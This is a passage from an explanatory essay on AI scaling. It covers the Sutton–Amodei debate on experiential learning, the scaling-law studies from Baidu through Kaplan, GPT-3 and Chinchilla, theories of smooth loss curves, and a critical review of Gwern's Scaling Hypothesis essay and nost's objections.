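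Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add experience later. Sutton replied that nothing prevents this in principle, but that in every earlier case people became locked into the human-knowledge approach and lost. He offered a psychological explanation but called it speculation. AlphaGo only partly fits the pattern he described. It began by learning from human games, which did not stop DeepMind from going on to build AlphaGo Zero, which used none. But AlphaGo Zero started over from random play and became stronger than AlphaGo, as Sutton would have predicted.

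Andrew Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, objects that learning everything from scratch would take an enormous amount of computation. Evolution and human culture have already done a great deal of trial and error, and a system that imitates text can inherit the results with much less computation. Sutton could say that this matters less as computation gets cheaper. But it could delay his kind of system for a long time, and the essay doesn't help estimate how long.

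Rogers makes a different argument, that Go is a poor guide to language. A Go program can play unlimited games and learn from the rules exactly who won, but somebody has to write each text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. She argues that a system learning human knowledge must depend on people. Synthetic data, which is text a model generates for training, does not remove that dependence. In slides for a 2026 conference, she says that such text can teach a model the form of a summary but cannot supply the facts in it.

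Sutton also calls synthetic data "a big mistake," but he wants to take people out of the process, while Rogers wants developers to credit and reward the people who write. Javed gave Sequoia Capital the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how such flight works before they could make synthetic data for it, whereas the drone could find out by flying. The host, Sonya Huang, replied that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed said that teams of engineers keep correcting those simulators, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. Rogers, however, asks who would pay for the mistakes if a company's customer-service chatbot learned from experience with real customers.

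Settling the dispute would require comparing systems that start from human text with systems of similar scale that learn only from experience, to see which gain more from additional compute. Nobody has built a system that learns only from experience at close to the size of a leading language model.

### Amodei's reply

In February 2026 Patel put a version of Sutton's objection to Amodei, arguing that a true learner would not need specially built training environments. Amodei replied that reinforcement learning was a red herring, because the same question arises about pretraining. Developers pretrain a model on text varied enough that it can cope with sentences it has not seen. He credits this variety for GPT-2 generalising better than GPT-1, and he sees reinforcement learning going the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, until the skills become general.

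This answers the point about environments well, since a training exercise need not be an end in itself. It is weaker as evidence, because GPT-2 was larger than GPT-1 as well as more broadly trained, and Amodei's claim that reinforcement learning would generalise as broadly as pretraining had was still partly a prediction in February 2026.

Amodei then took up sample efficiency and agreed that it is puzzling that models need so much more data than people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day meets about 220 million in twenty years, and a trillion words of training data is more than 4,000 times as many. His explanation is that pretraining partly takes the place of evolution, because a model starts from random weights, whereas a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular senses and muscles. He ordered the forms of human adaptation from evolution through long-term and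 short-term learning to immediate reaction. Pretraining and reinforcement learning fall between evolution and a person's learning, and in-context learning falls between long-term and short-term learning.

The comparison makes the 4,000-fold difference less damning, because it counts evolution as part of a person's training. But it may help Sutton as much as Amodei. As Moravec noted, the human genome holds only a few billion bits, so evolution cannot have passed on anything like the contents of a library. It must have given us mostly the layout of the brain and a way of learning. If the human advantage comes from these, then people have a better learning method, which Sutton says language models lack.

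Amodei next argued that a trained model learns quickly from its context. A context of a million tokens can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read, but jobs last longer than that. A worker who takes in 150 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through a million tokens in about ten working days. Six months of work would take about 12 million tokens, not counting anything the worker sees. Patel said that context lengths had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed in roughly the same range. He added that users found models got worse when the context was very long. Amodei described both as engineering problems. Longer contexts need more memory on the chips, and a model trained on short contexts may do badly on long ones.

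Amodei also questioned how much learning on the job matters. He said programmers who use Anthropic's coding tool rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can read the whole codebase at once. Patel answered that code is unusual because so much of the necessary knowledge is written down. He gave the example of a video editor, who spends months learning what an audience likes. Amodei thought a capable enough model could study the previous videos, the comments and the edit history, and could ask the staff questions.

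Amodei concluded that broad training and in-context learning may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he said he was not certain. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He and Sutton disagree less than they sound, since both think that learning after release is possible and worth having. Amodei expects to get most of the way to that goal without it and to add it to existing models. But Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because the step sizes and the knowledge have to develop together.

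When Amodei says that the puzzle may not matter, he means that models can do the work of experts even if they learn inefficiently. Sutton predicts that something that learns better will eventually replace them, though he told Sequoia Capital that language models would have "a good run" first. Both could be right, but they disagree about how much of intelligence is still missing. Sutton puts the skilful use of language at 20 to 25 percent of intelligence, but gave no calculation. Amodei's forecast is easier to check. He told Patel there was an even chance that within one to three years an AI would do the video editor's job as well as a person with six months' experience of it.

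## The 2020 scaling laws

Moravec, Sutskever, Amodei and Sutton all expected more computation to bring better results, but none of them had published a formula for how much better. Amodei's former colleagues at Baidu, including Greg Diamos, made the first broad measurements. Their paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017), covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.

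For each task, the team took some of the best existing networks and divided the training data into samples, each about twice the size of the one before. They trained networks of many sizes on each sample, then scored the best network for each sample on the same held-out examples. This took about 50 years of GPU time. Once there was enough data for the networks to do better than guessing, the error followed a power law in every task.

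| Task | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification (first guess) | 0.309 | 51% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |

The last two rows use the loss, and the others use error rates. Existing theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would cut the error by at least two-thirds for every tenfold increase in data. Real tasks improved much more slowly, and language improved the slowest.

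Better designs lowered these curves but did not make them steeper. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and a better training algorithm reduced the character model's loss by about 5 percent but barely changed the slope. If this holds generally, a better design reduces loss by about the same percentage at every data size, and researchers can compare designs on small samples before paying for a large run, as Hestness and colleagues recommended.

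### Three formulas for the loss

Two years later, a team at OpenAI made similar measurements on transformers and also varied compute. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sam McCandlish led the work. They and two of their eight co-authors, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Two more of its founders, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, commented on drafts, as did Sutskever.

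Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They also varied the number of layers, their width and the context length. They excluded the parameters that turn tokens into numbers from their counts, because including them obscured the trend. The results fit three formulas, one for each factor that can limit a model's performance.

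| Limiting factor | Loss (nats per token) | Fall in loss with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | 16% |
| Data, *D* tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, *C* petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | 11% |

A nat is the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm, and equals about 1.44 bits. The large constants depend on how developers split text into tokens, so the exponents are the main finding. Each formula applies only when the other factors aren't limiting performance, and the compute formula also assumes the best model size for the budget. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, but the data trend covered only a little more than two.

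The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of the 48-layer design used for GPT-2. The type of network mattered more, as LSTMs matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. As the models improved on web pages, they also improved on books and Wikipedia, and the gap stayed roughly constant, so they were learning more than patterns specific to one collection of text.

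The formulas also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They also recommended stopping training while the loss was still about 10 percent above where it would eventually settle, because by then a larger model would be a better use of the compute.

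In October 2020 a larger OpenAI group, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, extended the measurements beyond text in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They trained transformers on images, video, pictures with captions and mathematics problems. The loss again followed a power law plus a constant, which represents the loss that no model could remove because the data are partly random. The exponents for compute ranged from about 0.1 to 0.19 outside text, so the curves were steeper than for language, but the recommended growth in model size was nearly the same for every type of data.

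### GPT-3 as a test of the curve

OpenAI had meanwhile made a much larger bet on these results. GPT-2 could already pick up tasks from its context, but it usually did them badly. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reasoned that in-context learning might improve with size as smoothly as the loss did, because it requires a model to store many skills in its parameters. To test this, they trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest, GPT-3, has 96 layers and about ten times as many parameters as any earlier model that uses all its parameters for every token.

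Brown and colleagues explained that they trained large models on unusually few tokens because of Kaplan's analysis. GPT-3 was still smaller than the optimal size under Kaplan's formula. For the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train it, the formula gives roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on how efficiently the run uses its compute.

The GPT-3 results fit the formula loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048), which *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses to estimate GPT-3's loss at about 1.73 nats per token. Increasing compute tenfold reduces the loss by about a tenth, because 10^(−0.048) is about 0.90. The last column below converts the loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigns to the correct next token.

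| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 3.64 | 2.42 | 8.9% |
| 36.4 | 2.16 | 11.5% |
| 364 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 17.7% |
| 36,400 | 1.55 | 21.2% |

By this formula, halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times as much compute. GPT-3 and the smaller models trained alongside it followed Kaplan's trend for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only slight deviations.

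Performance on many tasks improved too. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. Other researchers had recently noted that doubling a model's size had raised the best score by only 1.5 percentage points, and argued that growing hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the record from 68 to 76 percent with no examples in its context, and to 86 percent with a few. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, it scored 71 percent with examples, better than systems trained specially for the task. People who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52 percent of the time, little better than chance.

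The results were uneven, though. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 against 89.0 for the best specially trained system. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance. A software bug had also left some test questions in the training data, and OpenAI could not afford to train the model again. Brown and colleagues found that this had little effect on the scores for most tests.

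### Chinchilla: the same budget, a quarter of the size

Most developers followed GPT-3's example and made their models larger while keeping the training data at about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this wasted much of the compute. They trained more than 400 models and used three methods to estimate the best split between model size and data. The simplest was to fix the compute budget, train models of different sizes with just enough data to use it up, and see which had the lowest loss. Loss was higher for models that were too small to learn enough from the data and for models so large that the budget allowed too little training text. They repeated this for nine budgets to find how the best size changed with compute.

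All three methods gave nearly the same result, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. According to a16z, Amodei gave the same rule, saying that if compute grows by a factor of *n*, parameters and data should both grow by the square root of *n*. He concluded that the cost of running models would rise much more slowly than the cost of training them.

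Kaplan's team had reached a different answer mainly because of the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a run does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan's team used one schedule, suited to about 130 billion tokens, and judged shorter runs by the loss partway through, when the learning rate was still too high. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. The distortion was greatest at small budgets, where it made small models with more data look best. It faded as budgets grew, so the best model size seemed to rise faster than it really does. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

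Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. Gopher still did better in a few subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run. The result was good evidence for the rule, though it was only one comparison at large scale.

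The result is usually summarized as 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better used on a model with roughly 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the fitting and confidence intervals in one of the three methods, but the 20-to-1 rule remains in wide use. The rule covers only training compute. Developers now often train small models on far more data than it recommends, because small models are cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

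Chinchilla upheld the main finding of 2020. Loss still fell as a power law, and stopping training before a model had learned all it could was still the more efficient use of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β. *E* is the unpredictability of text itself, the second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little training data. Enlarging the model reduces only the second term, so if a developer neglects data, most of the loss that could still be removed comes from the third.

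The correction also helped with a problem that Kaplan and colleagues had found in their equations. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. They estimated that the two predictions would cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of that point four months later. If data instead grow with the square root of compute, Kaplan's data exponent makes the loss fall as *C*^(−0.0475), almost exactly the rate in his compute formula. The crossing therefore resulted largely from the advice to increase data slowly, and losses have kept falling well past that point.

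### A smooth loss and sudden skills

Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in the loss might hide large changes in what a model can do. They compared it to economic growth, which is steady overall but can't be used to predict which technologies will appear. GPT-3's arithmetic soon provided an example, improving sharply between two model sizes with no corresponding jump in the loss curve. The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right and less than 10 percent of every harder kind of problem. The 175-billion-parameter model got all the two-digit additions right and 80 percent of the three-digit ones.

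Memorisation cannot explain much of this. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17. When the model was wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1.

Part of the suddenness comes from how people score answers. Suppose an answer takes five steps and counts only if all five are right. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its accuracy on the whole answer rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. Amodei described a similar pattern to Patel in 2023, in which the probability a model assigns to the correct answer may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand while the model still appears unable to add. In such cases, researchers could see a skill coming by measuring that probability, but they would still need to know which skill to look for and how much further the probability had to rise before the skill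 became useful.

Other abilities followed model size more closely. Scores on TriviaQA rose smoothly, probably because a larger model can store more facts. But on the hardest round of a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, every model except the largest stayed near chance, and no model could reliably spell a word backwards. Knowing the loss in advance would not have been enough to predict which tasks would follow which pattern.

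The image and mathematics experiments gave mixed evidence about how well loss measures ability. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to recognise objects, larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where the original loss had almost stopped falling. The last small reductions in loss may therefore carry much of the useful information. In mathematics, larger models did better on problems harder than those in their training data, but only as much as their improvement on problems like those they had trained on would suggest, so size gave them no extra ability to go beyond the examples.

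### Why are the curves so smooth?

Amodei gave Patel a tentative explanation based on the frequency of patterns in language. A model first learns common patterns, such as which parts of speech follow each other, and then increasingly rare and subtle ones. This could produce a power law. If the *k*-th most common pattern occurs in proportion to 1/*k*^1.1, then once a model has learned the first *n* patterns, the share left to learn is proportional to *n*^(−0.1). Learning ten times as many patterns therefore removes about a fifth of what is left. Amodei thought this explained why gains were steady, but not why they were so smooth in both parameters and data.

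Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, took a more geometrical approach, treating a network roughly as a way to interpolate between data points. The dimension *d* of the data is the number of independent ways in which examples can differ. Halving the distance between points takes four times as many points in 2 dimensions, and 2⁵⁰ times as many in 50. If more parameters allow finer spacing, and the error shrinks with the fourth power of the spacing, then the loss falls as *N*^(−4/*d*). Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for language would correspond to about 53 dimensions.

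Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in small experiments where one network learned to imitate another and they could set the dimension themselves. They also tested it on image classifiers and language models. The theory is attractive because it connects the slope to something researchers can measure separately, but nobody can set the dimension of real language that way.

Recent work has mostly returned to the statistics of text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes as popular the idea that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, but questions how well some of the simplified models behind such theories represent language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, which gives the frequency of words by rank, and derives the rate at which new words appear as a text gets longer. With further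 assumptions, it then derives the rate at which the text's total information grows, and from that the scaling law. This leaves open why language has these properties and what fixes the exponents.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted an exponent. They measured how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to guess as the context grows. From these measurements alone, they calculated how the loss should fall with more data. The predictions closely matched models they trained from scratch on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is progress, but the theory covers only the case where data are the limit, not the effects of model size and compute, which Kaplan and colleagues had found especially mysterious.

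Without a full theory, nobody can predict where a scaling curve will bend, so the case for extrapolating it rests on how far it has already held.

### From a loss to human-level AI

Of the three claims behind "scaling works", the 2020 laws strongly support only predictability, and only for the loss. Chinchilla showed that a curve can look very regular even when the training recipe behind it is wrong.

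The sufficiency claim depends on a link between loss and human ability, but roughly human-level loss did not give GPT-3 human-level ability. Kaplan's text averaged 4.3 characters per token, so GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character, slightly better than the 0.7 bits usually given for people. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from different text, but GPT-3 was plainly less capable than a person. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure prediction would "hit limits", and suggested learning the objective from people, adding reinforcement learning, or training on images as well. Amodei and Kaplan were both coauthors, so in 2020 neither was publicly committed to the view that a larger GPT-3 would be enough.

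The scaling laws can turn a forecast of compute into a forecast of loss. If compute grew tenfold a year from GPT-3's level, the formula would give a loss of 1.55 after one year and 1.39 after two. But there was no agreed loss at which a model would count as human-level, so a forecast of loss did not give a date for human-level AI. That required a separate argument about what a model still had to learn to remove the remaining loss, which Gwern offered in the same month that GPT-3 appeared.

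## Gwern's essay on GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in response to GPT-3, which had surprised him. Other large models of the time had led him to think that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that developers would find it hard to justify going much beyond 100 billion parameters. In the 2000s he had distrusted the whole idea of scaling as numerology, because nobody then had a general algorithm that could use extra compute. GPT-3 changed his mind because it was so much larger than earlier models and still improved as OpenAI had forecast from its scaling curves. He kept adding to the essay for years, and one note is dated October 2025.

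### One architecture or many modules

According to Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, researchers need only find one architecture that scales well and can be applied almost uniformly, as brain tissue seems to be, and then train larger and larger networks on varied data. His examples of such architectures are convolution and self-attention, the part of a transformer that lets tokens exchange information. More sophisticated behaviour appears as the networks grow because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. Gwern compares the larger networks to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

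The weak hypothesis is that human-level AI needs a number of different modules, each doing the work of some part of a mammal's brain. On this view, researchers have to invent and tune the modules one at a time. The modules may be enormous, so compute still matters a lot, and a human-level system would be mostly a larger version of a rat-level one. But much of the inventing remains, and Gwern guessed in 2020 that it would take another decade or two.

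Gwern, an outsider to both companies, thought OpenAI held the strong hypothesis and DeepMind, particularly its co-founder Demis Hassabis, held the weak one. His evidence was DeepMind's interest in neuroscience and its development of systems such as Agent57, a game-playing program that combined many separate techniques. His description fits OpenAI imperfectly, since the GPT-3 paper described pure prediction as likely to reach a limit.

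Gwern did not expect a larger GPT-3 to be enough either, though he thought GPT was a big part of what was needed. He imagined a model 100 times larger, trained on text, video and robot data, at the centre of a system that also planned ahead and learned by reinforcement. A supporter of the weak hypothesis could call that system a set of modules. The two hypotheses imply different research priorities, but it might be hard to tell from a finished system which one was right.

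### When shortcuts stop paying

Gwern's phrase "the blessings of scale" refers to the way neural networks often become easier to work with as the network, the data and the problem grow, whereas in most research bigger problems are harder. The networks train more stably, learn faster and generalise better.

One of his examples comes from video games with many levels. Agents trained on a few hundred levels learned to solve those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. Another example is Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, whose network trained on a huge number of randomly varied simulations. The network learned to test how the hand was behaving and adjust to it, although nobody designed it to do so.

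To explain this, Gwern suggests that a large network contains a vast number of smaller possible models, and that training finds the superficial ones first. Gwern's slogan is "neural nets are lazy". With only a few examples of addition, memorising is the easier solution, because a network can probably store tens of thousands of answers in less space than a general method needs. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and 81 million pairs of four-digit ones. Each extra digit makes the table of answers a hundred times longer, while the rule for carrying a 1 stays the same. With enough varied examples, memorising predicts badly or takes up too much of the network, and training shifts towards the general method, perhaps quite suddenly.

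Gwern explains in-context learning in the same way. Internet text contains many small tasks that differ slightly from one another, so learning a general way to pick up tasks eventually becomes easier than memorizing each one. He supposes that GPT-2 was too small or too briefly trained to do this, and that GPT-3 was not.

The explanation fits GPT-3's success at sums mostly absent from its training data. Gwern presents it as a mixture of theories that researchers were still debating, and it gives no way to calculate how large a network must be before a shortcut stops helping. He admits he knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, where GPT-3's new abilities would appear.

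In a later appendix, Gwern extends the argument to agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. Text by people is full of plans and actions, so a model that predicts it well learns to imitate agents. He doubts that developers could prevent this by removing human data. A model that predicts only Pluto's orbit doesn't need the concept of a goal, but one that had to predict thousands of unrelated systems might do best to treat each of them as minimising or maximising something, as physicists often do to simplify a calculation. He offers no experiment and says that the amount of variety needed is an empirical matter.

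### From letter frequencies to reasoning

*The Scaling Hypothesis* mainly argues that a model can't predict text as well as a person does without understanding what the person understands. Gwern calls this the pretraining thesis and describes the stages of training. The losses he gives are rough illustrations based on small networks he had watched learn to predict one character at a time.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
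|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, with punctuation and plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order for some sentences to mean something |
| 1–2 | Pronouns, genre and a few convincing sentences in a row |
| About 0.7 | What people know when they do the same task |

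The early stages are quick because every character offers a chance to learn about spelling. Later lessons come up rarely and barely change the average loss. In one of Gwern's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that does not understand pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its total loss on the sentence. The sentence has 73 characters, so understanding pronouns lowers the loss by only 0.014 bits per character. If one sentence in a hundred contained such a choice, the average improvement would be 0.00014 bits per character.

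Other mistakes are rarer still. A model may write that somebody is alive and, ten sentences later, that the same person is dead. It may predict that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or lose track of what each guest at a dinner party is plotting. Gwern argues that once a model has learned the easy patterns, only errors like these separate it from a human reader, so the last few hundredths of a bit are the most valuable. He compares them to the decisions in a person's life. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or climb the stairs. People differ mostly in rare choices, and a single one can put somebody in prison.

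Gwern admits that this argument had never convinced him, though he could find no fault in its logic. Many methods would in theory produce intelligence given an impossibly large computer, and he thought that learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. The models might be too small by many orders of magnitude, or their architecture might be incapable of abstraction. A model might also keep lowering its loss by absorbing more facts without ever learning to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 worked, and he concluded that the approach had only needed more compute and data than anyone had been willing to risk on it.

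Gwern should have given more weight to his worry about facts. GPT-3 roughly matched people on average loss without coming near them in ability. A model can beat people on average by knowing more names, dates and stock phrases, while doing worse on the few passages that require thought. Gwern's conclusion follows only for a model that predicts every passage as well as a person would, and we can't tell that from its average loss. The human figure is also uncertain. Gwern quotes a passage that puts Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate for English, based on people guessing the next character, between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

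### Bits, nats and the cost of human level

Gwern also estimated how far the loss would fall. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, a drop of roughly half. Using OpenAI's formula, he predicted a loss of 1.24 for a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. He asked what abilities a further 30 percent drop would bring, given how many had come from halving the loss.

The halving appears to come from mixing units. Gwern read GPT-2's perplexity off a graph as about 10. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, and its logarithm is the loss. He took the logarithm to base 2, which gives the loss in bits, but the formula he used for GPT-3 gives it in nats.

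| Model | Loss as Gwern gives it | Loss in nats per token | Fall from the row above, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 | 2.30 | |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 25% |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 1.24 | 28% |

So the loss fell by about a quarter from GPT-2 to GPT-3, though this is approximate because the two losses come from different collections of text. The correction helps Gwern's argument, because GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss than he thought, and the next step on his curve would be about as large as the last one.

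In a footnote, Gwern estimated what it would take to reach human level, an extrapolation he called irresponsible. Human scores were scarce and some were guesses, but he supposed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person. Halving its loss would take 2.2 million times as much compute and cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices, which he compared to what invading Iraq cost the United States. If the compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, somebody would train such a model in 2027. If budgets stayed modest and developers waited while the price of compute halved every 16 months, the cost would drop to about $1 billion in 2038.

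The human scores Gwern had found were perplexities, and halving a perplexity lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, in this case to 1.04. Under the formula, reaching that loss would take about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute and cost closer to $200 billion. Both estimates depend on a guess about how well people predict text, so the fiftyfold difference between them mainly shows how little the loss formula could help predict when human-level AI would arrive.

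### Cheap machines and missing conviction

Gwern asked why only OpenAI had built such a model, a question the scaling-law papers had not addressed. In his view, money was not the obstacle. Training GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million, about what IBM reportedly spent on the final version of Deep Blue. He thought $10 million to $100 million would pay for models with trillions of parameters. A model that cost 100 times as much as GPT-3 would still cost only one or two percent as much as the Manhattan Project, and the fusion reactor ITER had received more than 5,000 times GPT-3's budget.

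He describes this as a hardware overhang, meaning that the computing power needed for a capability exists but nobody is using it for that purpose. Supercomputers went to physicists and climate scientists. Moravec had predicted in 1998 that AI researchers would have to wait until they could afford the necessary power themselves, and AlexNet ran on two graphics cards with a list price of about $500 each. An anecdote from the AI researcher Peter Norvig shows how the wait held back research. As a student around 1981, he and some friends built a neural network, ran it for two days, saw no result and gave up. Gwern calculates that a 2020 graphics chip would have done the same work in under a millisecond.

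A second overhang exists between training and use. A developer pays for training once and can then run thousands of copies of the model on the same machines. The developer can also compress the model into smaller ones or adapt it to other tasks for a fraction of the original cost.

Gwern reasoned that if other companies could afford to compete, they hadn't done so because they didn't believe in scaling. In Gwern's view, Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories at the time, was too concerned with products. The other, DeepMind, had secure funding from Google and saw no need to bet everything on one idea. OpenAI could never outspend DeepMind on DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by trusting the scaling curves. It set up a for-profit company to raise the money, and each success could bring in funds for the next model. By late October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper,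 nobody else had announced a comparable model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters.

This is the most original part of the essay, but it has little evidence behind it. Gwern relied on what companies had published and on tweets from researchers who scorned scaling. For a year or more, a company quietly building a large model would have looked much the same from outside as one that wasn't. DeepMind published Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, in December 2021.

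### Scoring the predictions

Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He wrote that rivals lacked conviction, which money could not buy. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he reported that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling and that Facebook was releasing a model like GPT-3. He also made predictions for the next two years and has since added his own verdicts to many of them.

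| Prediction in May 2022 | Gwern's later verdict |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Wrong |
| Someone will get around to generating music | Right |
| Neural networks will take over from older methods for data in tables | Largely right |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them | Not yet shown; researchers moved on |
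| Continual learning will come naturally from training on a stream of new data | Research supports it, but developers do not yet use it |
| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's model for many kinds of task, may or may not generalise well | Unknown; Google turned to language models instead |
| At least one development will surprise everybody | Right, and it was probably ChatGPT |

Gwern calls the first of these his most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT's popularity led Google to merge its two laboratories and concentrate on a competing language model. In his defense, he says that nobody, even inside OpenAI, expected a somewhat better model with a convenient web page to have that effect. This is a reasonable defense of his timing, but he had attributed the lack of competition to a deep and lasting difference in belief, and that difference disappeared within months of ChatGPT becoming popular.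 Companies may have needed proof of demand more than philosophical conviction.

His technical forecasts were more accurate. In the 2020 essay he asked whether GPT-3 would start a race towards huge models that handle several kinds of data and learn by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, and in a 2025 note he answered "Roughly, yes". In 2022 he also suggested that progress in mathematics might be a surprise, because language models were improving at code and could be combined with search. He was too pessimistic about self-driving cars. He foresaw no major progress, but Waymo opened its driverless taxis to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024.

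### "Larger language models may disappoint you"

A blogger who signs as "nost" published one of the most careful objections. In nost (2021), *larger language models may disappoint you*, the case made by Gwern and others has four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more compute and data.
2. The loss could go on falling until only the true randomness of text remains.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
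4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

nost accepted the first three and doubted the fourth. If the abilities that matter lie in the last tiny sliver of loss, reaching them might take 100 more orders of magnitude of compute. Gwern's reason for accepting the fourth step was that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2, so nost asked how anyone knew that.

OpenAI had mostly tested GPT-3 by giving it a prompt with a few solved examples. The score on such a test depends on both whether the model can do the task and whether it can identify which task the tester wants done. A larger model may do better at the second without having improved much at the first. In translation, for instance, the examples mostly made clear what the tester wanted, since no model learns French from 100 pairs of sentences. Another blogger, janus, had found that when GPT-3 failed without examples,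 it often simply repeated the French instead of attempting a translation.

A comparison with BERT, an earlier language model, was more awkward for Gwern's argument. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as a version of BERT 500 times smaller with some extra training on the task. Either the prompts failed to bring out most of GPT-3's ability, or the extra size had helped little. nost expected larger models to be useful "but banal". They would make fewer slips and produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but these improvements would not lead to much.

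Some of this needed correcting within months. In notes from November 2021, nost acknowledged a new way of tuning prompts that brought GPT models level with BERT models of similar size, which showed that better methods could reveal hidden ability. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, also included two tasks on which performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters, although the post had said such jumps hardly ever happened.

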